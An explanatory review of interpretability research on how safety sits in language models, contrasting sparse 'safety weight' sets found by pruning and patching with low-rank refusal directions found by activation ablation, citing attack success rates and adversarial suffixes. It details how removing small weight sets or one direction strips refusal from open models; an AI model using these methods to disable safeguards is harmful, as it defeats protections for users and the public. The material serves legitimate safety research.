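# Sparse Safety Weights and Low-Rank Safety Directions: Two Claims About Where Safety Sits in a Language Model

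## What would it mean for safety to be located somewhere in a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. The companies that release chat models tune those numbers so that, among other things, the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Researchers want to know which part of the arithmetic produces these refusals. With that knowledge, a developer could protect that part while adapting the model to a new task, but anyone with a copy of the model could also remove it.

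Two papers give different answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced the safety of Meta's Llama-2 chat models to about 3% of their weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the activations carries refusal. A set of weights and a direction among activations are different kinds of object, though people often cite the two results as if they were one. Understanding the difference requires some knowledge of how these models compute.

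### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A weight is a number set during training that stays the same for every prompt until somebody edits the model. An activation is a number that the model computes from the weights and the prompt to predict the next word, so activations change with the prompt. In the simplest case, the model multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to get new activations y = Wx. A change to an entry of W is permanent, but a change to an entry of x affects only one computation, so an experimenter has to repeat it at every step to make the effect last.

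Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2). That vector is the start of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Leaving out some normalisation, one layer makes two additions to the vector x at token position i:

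```
x̃ᵢ  =  xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)
xᵢ′ =  x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)
```

Attention uses information from all positions up to i, so it can carry it from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on position i alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard design, and they have a structure that matters for everything below. An MLP first computes some thousands of hidden values, mⱼ = f(x·kⱼ), each by comparing the residual stream with a stored vector kⱼ. It then outputs the sum of mⱼvⱼ over all j. One hidden value, together with the weights that compute it and the vector vⱼ, makes up an MLP unit, and vⱼ is the unit's write vector. The write vector stays fixed after training; the prompt only determines how much of it goes into the stream. (Llama-2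 and similar models use a second stored vector, a gate, to compute each mⱼ. The sum has the same form.)

This picture comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units. For at least about 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single unit. So a layer's output is usually a blend, and a single unit's write vector may be a poor guide to what the layer does. Units also cannot compare tokens, as attention can. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) therefore concludes that whatever units contribute to safety must come from reworking signals already in the stream.

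### Three things called a "neuron"

Weight attribution means scoring weights by how much a chosen behaviour depends on them. The weights that a method selects as important for safety form a safety weight set. Reports of such sets usually use the term "safety neurons", which has at least three meanings.

| Object | Size in a model of width 4,096 | Who calls it a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Weight entry: one scalar in a matrix | 1 number | Wei and colleagues |
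| Weight row: all the entries that produce one output value of a matrix | 4,096 numbers, if the matrix reads from the residual stream | Zhao and colleagues, who count columns too |
| MLP unit: a hidden value with its weights and its write vector | 2 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 3 with a gate | Chen and colleagues |

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the middle definition in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the last in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, and note that the term can refer to a single dimension of any activation.

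Percentages do not carry over from one meaning of location to another. Chen and colleagues' figure of about 5% is a share of MLP units, which excludes attention weights. Changing 3% of weight entries, spread evenly, would alter about 120 entries in every row of 4,096, while changing 0.5% of rows would leave the other 99.5% untouched. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) mixes these meanings when it cites Chen and colleagues' units beside Zhao and colleagues' rows and columns and concludes that such studies collectively put safety in less than 1% of all parameters. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, find no consensus on the right unit. Their list of candidates also includes whole layers and the weights of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model so that fine-tuning takes less compute.

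### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Nearly all of this work measures one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, mostly for practical reasons. Lists of harmful requests already exist, and refusals are easy to count because they tend to contain stock phrases. Wei and colleagues built their safety data from harmful instructions paired with refusals, and counted an attack as successful when the response contained no such phrases. Arditi and colleagues also matched phrases like "I'm sorry", but they added a safety score from a second model that classifies text as harmful or not, because phrase matching cannot distinguish a harmful answer from an incoherent one.

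A model's refusal rate can fall sharply without its rate of harmful answers rising. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of direct harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. A drug-discovery agent built on it refused only 8.7% but gave harmful answers to only 1.3%. A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology prompts, scores models by the share of requests they rightly refuse minus the share they wrongly refuse. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test but scored close to zero.

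Developers have moved away from refusal as the goal of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded each answer by its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a partial answer without dangerous detail could score well. Refusing is also sometimes the wrong response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on users who disclose suicidal thoughts, distinguishes refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with a person in distress.

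Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate even inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing activations along the refusal direction usually makes the model refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the request is harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in the open model GPT-OSS, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A study that locates refusal has therefore located one result of the model's safety training, but perhaps not the part that recognises harm.

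### Sparsity and rank

"Sparse" and "low-rank" both suggest smallness, but they measure different things. Sparsity is about how few entries of a matrix are non-zero, or how few a method selects. Rank is the number of independent directions that the matrix can produce as output. Three small matrices are enough to show the difference:

```
A = 5 0 0      B = 1 0 0      C = 1 1 1
    0 0 0          0 1 0          1 1 1
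    0 0 0          0 0 1          1 1 1
```

A has one non-zero entry, and all its outputs lie along the first axis, so it is sparse and has rank 1. B is also sparse, with three non-zero entries out of nine, but it returns every vector unchanged, so its outputs fill all three dimensions and its rank is 3. C has no zeros, so it is fully dense. The three numbers in any output of C are equal, so every output lies on the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1), and C has rank 1.

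Changing the coordinates can also change a matrix's sparsity, but not its rank. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along (1, 1, 1), C becomes a matrix with a single 3 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its rank is still 1. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) proves more generally that a low-rank matrix cannot be very sparse unless its row or column space lies close to the coordinate axes. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) points out that when a matrix is both sparse and low-rank, as A is, there is no basis for choosing one label over the other.

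This matters for language models because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that if you rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model's behaviour would not change. The rotation would, however, change which weight entries are large and which are small. The hidden values of an MLP are an exception, because the function f acts on each one separately, which fixes the axes.

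Removing a direction from an activation vector x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, x becomes x − r̂(r̂·x). For the direction (1, 1, 1), the part subtracted is Cx/3, a vector whose entries all equal the average of x's entries, so (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1). The edit has rank 1 and changes every coordinate.

Matrices in trained models rarely have exactly low rank, because small components fill the remaining dimensions. Stable rank is less sensitive to these components. It is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 102/100, or 1.02.

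### What an intervention can show

To find out whether a part of a model matters, researchers change it and see how the output changes. They set weights to zero, remove or add a direction, or copy activations from one model into another (patching). If removing the part stops the model from refusing, the part was necessary for refusal in that model as it stood. If adding the part makes the model refuse when it otherwise wouldn't, the part was sufficient, given that the rest of the model was working. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on their direction and call it necessary and sufficient. When they added the direction to Google's Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. This shows that the direction can trigger a refusal, but not that it detects harm.

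Both tests are too easy to pass if the part can be large. Chen and colleagues note that patching enough units from a safety-trained model will always restore safety. Similarly, removing enough of a model destroys refusal along with everything else. Phrase matching makes this worse because a model that produces gibberish never outputs "I'm sorry", so the attack counts as successful. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without first sparing those that general ability depends on, safety vanished, but average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. An intervention must therefore also be specific, changing safety behaviour while leaving other abilities nearly unchanged.

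A random control is also useful, because zeroing any half per cent of rows might break refusal, not just zeroing the chosen ones. Zhao and colleagues ran this control on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Switching off their selected rows and columns raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off an equal number of random ones raised it to 6.0%.

The control has to match the selected set in layer and weight size as well as number. Layers may differ in how much damage they tolerate, so Chen and colleagues drew the same number of random units from each layer as their safety set contained. Size is harder to match. Attribution scores often multiply a weight by some measure of its influence, which favours large weights, so a random set of mostly small ones is a weak control. Random controls are even weaker for directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096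 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing, and removing almost any direction computed from real activations would have a larger effect. A fairer control is a direction computed in the same way from a contrast unrelated to harm.

### The two claims

Let N be the number of weights in a model and d its width. Let R be its refusal rate on harmful requests and U its score on ordinary tasks. The sparse-weights claim is then:

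> There is a set of at most eN weight entries such that altering only those entries changes R by at least Δ and lowers U by at most c.

And the low-rank claim:

> There is a k-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, with k much smaller than d, such that altering activations only within that subspace changes R by at least Δ and lowers U by at most c.

Both sentences are informative only when e, k and c have specific values. If e = 1 or k = d, the alteration may affect everything, and if c is large, an alteration that ruins the model would still qualify. In Wei and colleagues' main result, e is below 0.03, the attack success rate is close to 1 and accuracy stays above 0.5, so c is about 0.08. In Arditi and colleagues' result, k = 1. There, the limit on c makes sense for removing the direction but hardly for adding it to every prompt, since a model that refuses questions about yoga has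 lost much of its usefulness.

e and k are not on a common scale. Three per cent of a seven-billion-weight model is roughly 200 million weights, whereas a direction in the same model is a list of 4,096 numbers, though many weights may help produce it. Both claims also require only that such a set or subspace exists, so two attribution methods could pick entirely different weights and each satisfy the sparse-weights claim. Li and colleagues call a set of weights a safety region only if different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same weights.

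## What is the evidence that a small set of weights carries safety?

The sparse-weights claim grew out of pruning, the practice of setting a model's least important weights to zero so that it takes less memory and runs faster. Pruning requires a score for how much each weight matters. Wei and colleagues took two existing scores, computed them on refusals instead of ordinary text, and looked at the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest. They searched two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, for the smallest set of weights that contributes only to safety.

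### Scoring a weight

The direct way to find out whether a weight matters is to set it to zero and run the model again, but nobody can do that seven billion times. The SNIP score estimates the result instead. Take a harmful request and the model's refusal, and define the loss L = −log p(refusal | request), which is small when the model finds the refusal likely. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as the weight w changes. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w. SNIP drops the sign and averages over the examples:

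```
SNIP(w)  =  average over examples of  | w · ∂L/∂w |
```

If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, zeroing w would raise the loss by about 0.1, so this example contributes 0.1 to the score. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with w and that no other weight changes. Neither assumption holds when an experimenter removes millions of weights together. A SNIP ranking is therefore a guess about which weights matter, and testing it requires removing them.

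The Wanda score needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input that the weight acts on:

```
Wanda(w)  =  |w| · ‖x‖
```

Here x lists the values that this input takes over all the tokens of the responses. The score estimates how much the output of one matrix would change without the weight. A large weight whose input takes large values scores highly even if later layers don't use the result, whereas SNIP estimates the effect on the model's final prediction. SNIP did slightly better in Wei and colleagues' early experiments, and they used it for their main result.

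### Subtracting what general ability needs

A weight can score highly on refusals without being specific to safety. Writing "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" requires English grammar, so the weights that supply the grammar will score highly too. This is why removing the top-scored weights cut accuracy on the six ordinary tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is roughly as accurate as random guessing, which would average about 0.375 because three of the tasks have two possible answers and the other three normally have four.

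Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight twice, once on the refusals and once on ordinary instructions and answers with anything related to safety filtered out. The second score measures utility, their word for general ability. They then removed only the set difference, meaning the weights that rank high for safety but not for utility.

With this subtraction, removing the selected weights destroyed refusal while the model could still do the ordinary tasks. These are four of the configurations they report:

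| Model | Weight entries removed | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, adversarial suffix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.86% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.41% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.72% | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.46% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters that an attacker has optimised to make a model comply. The 13B model gives cleaner evidence than the 7B model because, when both were intact, the 13B model resisted every suffix while the 7B model failed against some. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 13B model still refused most requests without a suffix but hardly ever refused those with one. So removing a very small set of weights weakens refusal before eliminating it.

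Wei and colleagues also tried to find safety components by training a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. The classifiers were over 95% accurate for more than half of the heads. Yet removing the best-scoring heads damaged safety less than removing the set difference did, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. Information about harm can be read from many places in the model, but refusal apparently doesn't depend on most of them.

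### What "3%" means

Wei and colleagues chose 3% as the upper limit for their search. They tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two rankings, kept those that removed less than 3% of the weights, and showed that some of these destroyed refusal with a tolerable loss of general ability. Weights beyond that 3% may also contribute to safety, and a better search might find a smaller set whose removal destroys refusal.

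The other 97% of the weights may also contribute to refusal. The set difference deliberately excludes every weight that matters a lot for both refusal and general ability, and the failed first experiment suggests that refusal depends heavily on those weights. The 3% it selects are weights that contribute to refusal and that the model can lose without losing much else.

The set is also scattered, partly because of how the method works. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of each matrix, so every row contributed the same share of candidates before the subtraction. This kind of ranking cannot show that safety sits in one layer or a few rows. Pruning researchers prefer it because it does less damage to language models, which is a good reason for pruning but is unrelated to where safety sits.

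The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 is also about a third of the model's margin over chance, since guessing gives 0.375. Only the sets below 1% left accuracy nearly intact, and those sets mattered mainly under attack.

Another doubt is that some of the selected weights may produce the wording of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever phrases such as "I am sorry" were missing. When they scored the weights again using only the opening words of each refusal, the trade-off between safety and accuracy was very similar. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own results on ten models that accept images as well as text. Removing 48 to 130 components, about 0.01% of what the paper counts as neurons, lowered refusal by 9% to 33%. Repeated searches in one model found backup components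 that the dominant ones had masked, first 76, then 22, then 7.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues studied what changes when a model receives safety training, rather than what a finished chat model can't do without. They took Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, taught each to follow instructions, and then trained it on pairs of answers in which people had marked the less harmful one. This gave them two versions of each model, one before safety training and one after.

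They ran both versions on the same text and recorded how active each MLP unit was at every token of the response. A unit's change score is the root mean square of the difference:

```
change(unit)  =  √ average over tokens of (activity before − activity after)²
```

Few units changed much. In Llama-2, only 876 had a change score above 0.1.

A unit may change without affecting safety, so Chen and colleagues tested the top-ranked units by patching. At each step, they ran the safety-trained version on the text so far, copied the activity of those units into the earlier version, and had the earlier version generate the next token. They scored the finished answers with a separate cost model, which gives lower scores to safer answers.

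Patching about 20,000 units (5.7% of the units in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) made the earlier version nearly as safe as the later one. Patching random units matched by layer had no effect. The effect also shrank quickly for blocks of 20,000 units from further down the ranking, so the ranking is informative. The patched models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

Chen and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 90% of the safety performance, which slightly overstates the result because it compares cost scores directly, and the models already had fairly good scores before patching. On a set of questions called BeaverTails, Gemma scored −8.2 before patching, −12.6 after it and −13.6 with full safety training. Patching therefore reached 93% of the final score but supplied only 81% of the improvement. On the same questions, the share of the improvement was 97%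 for Mistral and slightly over 100% for Llama-2. On HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, it was between 71% and 82% for the three models. These are still large effects for so few units.

The safety training method limits what the experiment can show about where safety sits. Chen and colleagues used a light form of training that gives each MLP unit a multiplier and leaves all other weights unchanged. This keeps every unit's write vector the same in both versions, which makes the comparison fair. But it also forces the whole difference between the versions to pass through MLP units, so the experiment couldn't have found safety in the attention weights. Developers usually train all the weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how that would affect the result.

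Unlike removal, patching shows that the activity of these 20,000 units is enough to make the earlier model safer, given the rest of that model. But the safety-trained version computes this activity with all of its units, and patching copies only the result, so other units may help to compute it. It is also unclear what these 20,000 units do. Chen and colleagues looked up which words the top units' write vectors promote and found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety.

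### Weights that promote harmful answers and weights that suppress them

SNIP's absolute value hides a distinction that matters a great deal for safety. Suppose that we compute the loss on a harmful answer instead of a refusal, so that a low loss means the model is likely to give the harmful answer. Consider three weights, all equal to 0.5:

- With a gradient of −0.2, the product w · ∂L/∂w is −0.1. Zeroing the weight raises the loss, so the weight promotes the harmful answer.
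- With a gradient of +0.2, the product is +0.1. Zeroing the weight lowers the loss, so the weight suppresses the harmful answer.
- With a gradient of −0.2 on half the examples and +0.2 on the other half, the weight has no consistent effect.

SNIP gives all three weights a score of 0.1. If an experimenter removes the promoting and suppressing weights together, their estimated effects cancel. A set chosen by absolute score can therefore include weights with opposing effects and weights with no average effect, and it may need to be large before either the promoting or the suppressing weights dominate. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026), which applies signed scores to refusal, also argues that a signed score identifies components whose removal should impair refusal, while an unsigned score identifies any component that changes the loss, in either direction.

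In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) mainly targeted the ability to produce harmful answers once refusal has failed, which is distinct from refusal. They scored weights on harmful answers and kept the sign of the scores, selecting the weights that promote such answers. They then excluded any weights that mattered for ordinary tasks. For this step they used absolute values, since a weight with a strong influence on general ability should be protected whether it helps or hurts.

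The resulting sets made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. In the Llama model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. To avoid just measuring extra refusals, Orgad and colleagues also tested the models with refusal disabled. A classifier rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing and how specific they were, so gibberish scored low. Removing these weights cut the average rating by 82% in the Llama model and by 95% and 91% in the Qwen models, and lowered trivia test scores by no more than five percentage points. The models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of usable instructions.

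Three controls make this result stronger than the earlier ones. Removing random weights, matched to the selected set in number and size within each matrix, had almost no effect, which answers the worry that attribution scores merely pick large weights. Removing the next weights in the ranking had a weaker effect than removing the selected set, so the set has no sharp edge. Finally, when Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual knowledge, the models lost facts and the ability to give harmful answers at about the same rate. This shows that the method doesn't find a small, separable set of weights for every ability.

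The effect has limits. When the prompt contained 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, the Llama model's rating fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. The removal also affected harmless topics, raising the same model's refusal rate on innocent questions about personal finance from 2% to 70%.

The weights in the 0.001% set make harmful answers possible, and removing them makes the model safer, so this figure is not a new estimate of Wei and colleagues' 3%. Orgad and colleagues also looked for a refusal set, which is a fairer comparison. They used signed scores to identify weights that suppress harmful answers, and the resulting set was about 2,600 times smaller than the one Wei and colleagues' method selected. Removing the smaller set lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85% to 6%, while removing the larger set lowered it to 11%. The two sets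 had almost no weights in common.

The sign probably explains only part of this gap. Wei and colleagues had computed unsigned scores on refusals. When Orgad and colleagues computed signed scores on refusals, removing the selected weights did not properly remove refusal. They found the small set only when they scored harmful answers. Refusals may be poor text to score because they repeat a few phrases that many weights can help produce. Whatever the reason, the size of a safety weight set depends heavily on what text the researcher scores and how.

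### Changes made by training, and whole circuits

Setting a weight to zero is a crude test because the weight was not zero at any earlier stage of training. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made a more natural comparison between two published versions of Meta's Llama models, a base version without refusal training and an "instruct" version with it. They looked for which of the differences between the two versions' weights carry refusal. Their method learns a ranking of weight rows directly from the model's behaviour, at many set sizes at once. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, like a Russian doll, which gives the method its name.

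Resetting 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their base values was enough to remove refusal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the harmfulness of its answers rose from 2.6 to 84. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 81.0 to 79.5, and its general knowledge didn't measurably change. A model with one billion weights needed 2%. Arora and colleagues trained the ranking on one collection of harmful requests, but the effect also appeared on another. The experiment shows that the finished model needed the changes to these weights in order to refuse, but not that copying them alone into the base model would make it refuse.

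Arora and colleagues also ran a gradient-based ranking on the same rows. At the same 1%, it raised harmfulness only to 59.5 and did far more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. The size of the smallest set a study reports therefore depends on the search method as well as the model, so all the percentages in this literature are best read as upper limits.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a safety circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them. It uses gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for each attention head and each weight row in the MLPs. Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the rows from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 5.5 percentage points. This result agrees well with the other removal experiments.

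Yu and colleagues make a bolder claim about a second circuit, which they extracted separately. It contains 0.32% of the heads (about three) and 1.38% of the rows. With everything else switched off, attack success was zero, and they conclude that the circuit is sufficient for safety. But they report only attack success for it, and a model that has lost nearly all of its components may write nothing harmful because it can't write at all. In their related experiment on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, one variant of the method also brought attack success to zero. Accuracy on MMLU had dropped to 26%, about the level of guessing, and they rightly attribute the zero to a collapsed model. The safety circuit needs the same accuracy check before it can be called sufficient. Orgad and colleagues claim only that their own set is necessary, and note that a model stripped down to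 the selected weights stops working.

Experiments that add refusal to a model give better evidence that a small set of weights can be sufficient for it. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) edited rows of weights chosen by attribution and made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, while they still answered most harmless requests fluently. Editing random rows from the same layers did not have this effect. Different attribution methods produced it through largely different rows, so several sets of rows were each sufficient.

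### Sparsity as a property of one model

Most of these experiments used models whose developers had not tried to spread safety across more components. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried this in *Addition by Subtraction*. During further training, they gradually removed the components that safety depended on most, so that the model had to relearn safe behaviour with others. Across four models, this made safety much harder to remove by pruning and cut the success rates of some attacks by up to 90%, while leaving general ability largely unaffected. *No Single Neuron of Failure* uses a similar approach and describes its set of refusal components as the dominant pathway for a model's current state, data and objective, rather than a fixed list.

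If training can spread safety across many weights, then a small set of safety weights reflects how a particular model learned to refuse, and safety doesn't have to be sparse in general. A sparse refusal circuit may also exist before safety training, which is the hypothesis *SafeEvo* (2026) starts from.

The table compares the main experiments. "Necessity" covers both removing a set and returning it to its earlier values.

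| Study | Unit of analysis | Fraction | Models | What the experiment showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Weight entry | Under 3%; under 1% with adversarial prompts | Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B | Necessity |
| Zhao and colleagues | Weight row or column | Under 1% | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Necessity |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP unit | 2.9% to 5.7% | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B | Sufficiency, with activity copied from a safety-trained model |
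| Orgad and colleagues, harmful answers | Weight entry | 0.0005% to 0.001% | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | Necessity for harmful answers |
| Orgad and colleagues, refusal | Weight entry | About 1/2,600 of the set from Wei and colleagues' method | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B | Necessity |
| Arora and colleagues | Weight row, as changed by training | 1% (8B), 2% (1B) | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B | Necessity of the changes |
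| Yu and colleagues, circuit removed | Attention head and weight row | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Necessity |
| Yu and colleagues, circuit alone | Attention head and weight row | 0.32% of heads, 1.38% of rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Sufficiency claimed, on attack success alone |

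## What is the evidence that one direction, or a few, carries refusal?

Unlike the sparse-weights claim, the low-rank claim is about activations, so its evidence begins with a comparison of the activations that different prompts produce.

### Why extracting a direction proves little

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by a method called difference-in-means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recording the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time. Then they average each set and subtract:

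```
r  =  average activation on harmful prompts  −  average activation on harmless prompts
```

The token position is usually in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

Subtracting one average from another always gives one vector, whatever happens inside the model. Suppose three kinds of harmful request shift a three-dimensional activation in three unrelated ways, by (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The average shift is (1, 1, 1), which looks like a single harm direction. But removing that direction from the first shift leaves (2, −1, −1), which is still 82% as long as the original. Extracting r is therefore no evidence that refusal is low-dimensional. Evidence has to come from changing activations along r and checking whether the model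 still refuses.

### Removing and adding the direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a vector for every layer and every template position after the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such positions yields 160 candidates. Among the candidates that induced refusal when added and barely changed predictions on harmless prompts when removed, they kept the one for each model whose removal lowered refusal most on 32 other harmful prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might simply block the word "I" in "I cannot".

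In one test, they removed the direction r from every activation, at all layers and tokens. In the other, they added r only at the layer it came from. They measured both effects by the log-odds that an answer opens with a typical refusal word, where 0 means even odds. Removal lowered the average on harmful prompts to between −4.2 and −14.4, depending on the model, and −4.2 corresponds to a probability of about 1.5%. Addition raised the average on harmless prompts to between 0.1 and 7.7, which corresponds to probabilities from just over 50% to more than 99.9%. The weakest result was for Llama-3 70B and the strongest for Llama-3 8B.

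These figures flatter the method somewhat, because they come from the same prompts that Arditi and colleagues used to choose the direction. They also found both effects in full answers to 200 new prompts. A further test, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, shows how much the removal effect depends on the model and its instructions. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer:

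| Model | Intact | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Llama-2's default prompt asks for safe answers and lists kinds of harmful content to avoid. With this prompt, the 70B model gave almost no harmful answers even without its refusal direction. So the direction was necessary for most of Llama-2's refusals without the prompt, but much less so with it. The prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller Qwen models still gave harmful answers to more than 75% of the requests with Llama-2's prompt.

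Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. On most tests the average loss was below 1%, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

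There is also some evidence that jailbreaks act on the same direction. In a test of one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B, the suffix reduced the direction's presence in the activations to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high.

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof, and accept that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Stopping refusal by removing a direction also does not show that it is the only one. If refusal needs several signals at once, removing any of them will stop it, so several different directions could each pass the removal test.

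### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such additional directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, rather than averaging activations. They trained it to make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, with a penalty if removal changed the answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions removed refusal about as well as difference-in-means directions, and lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 40% less on average.

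They then searched for whole regions of directions that work. A concept cone is the set of all mixtures of some perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N in which no vector has a negative share:

```
r  =  λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,     every λ ≥ 0, not all zero
```

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The shares can't be negative because a negative share could make one vector work against another. Every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. More of the sampled directions failed as the dimension grew, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

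This refutes the stronger reading of the low-rank claim, that only one direction works. The claim itself survives, even for k = 1, because it requires only that at least one direction works. Five dimensions is also very few compared with the width of the residual stream, which is 1,536 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested and 5,120 in the largest.

The vectors that span a cone are perpendicular, but they may still not be separate mechanisms. If v and r are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the amount of r in that activation unchanged, but it can change how much r later layers add. For example, if an MLP unit activates when v is present and its write vector is r, removing v keeps the unit from activating, so less r enters the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means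 direction. Removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. By penalising changes in these cosines during the search, they found several directions that nearly met this condition. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction, though each new direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better with each one added, and removing four was enough to outperform removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process.

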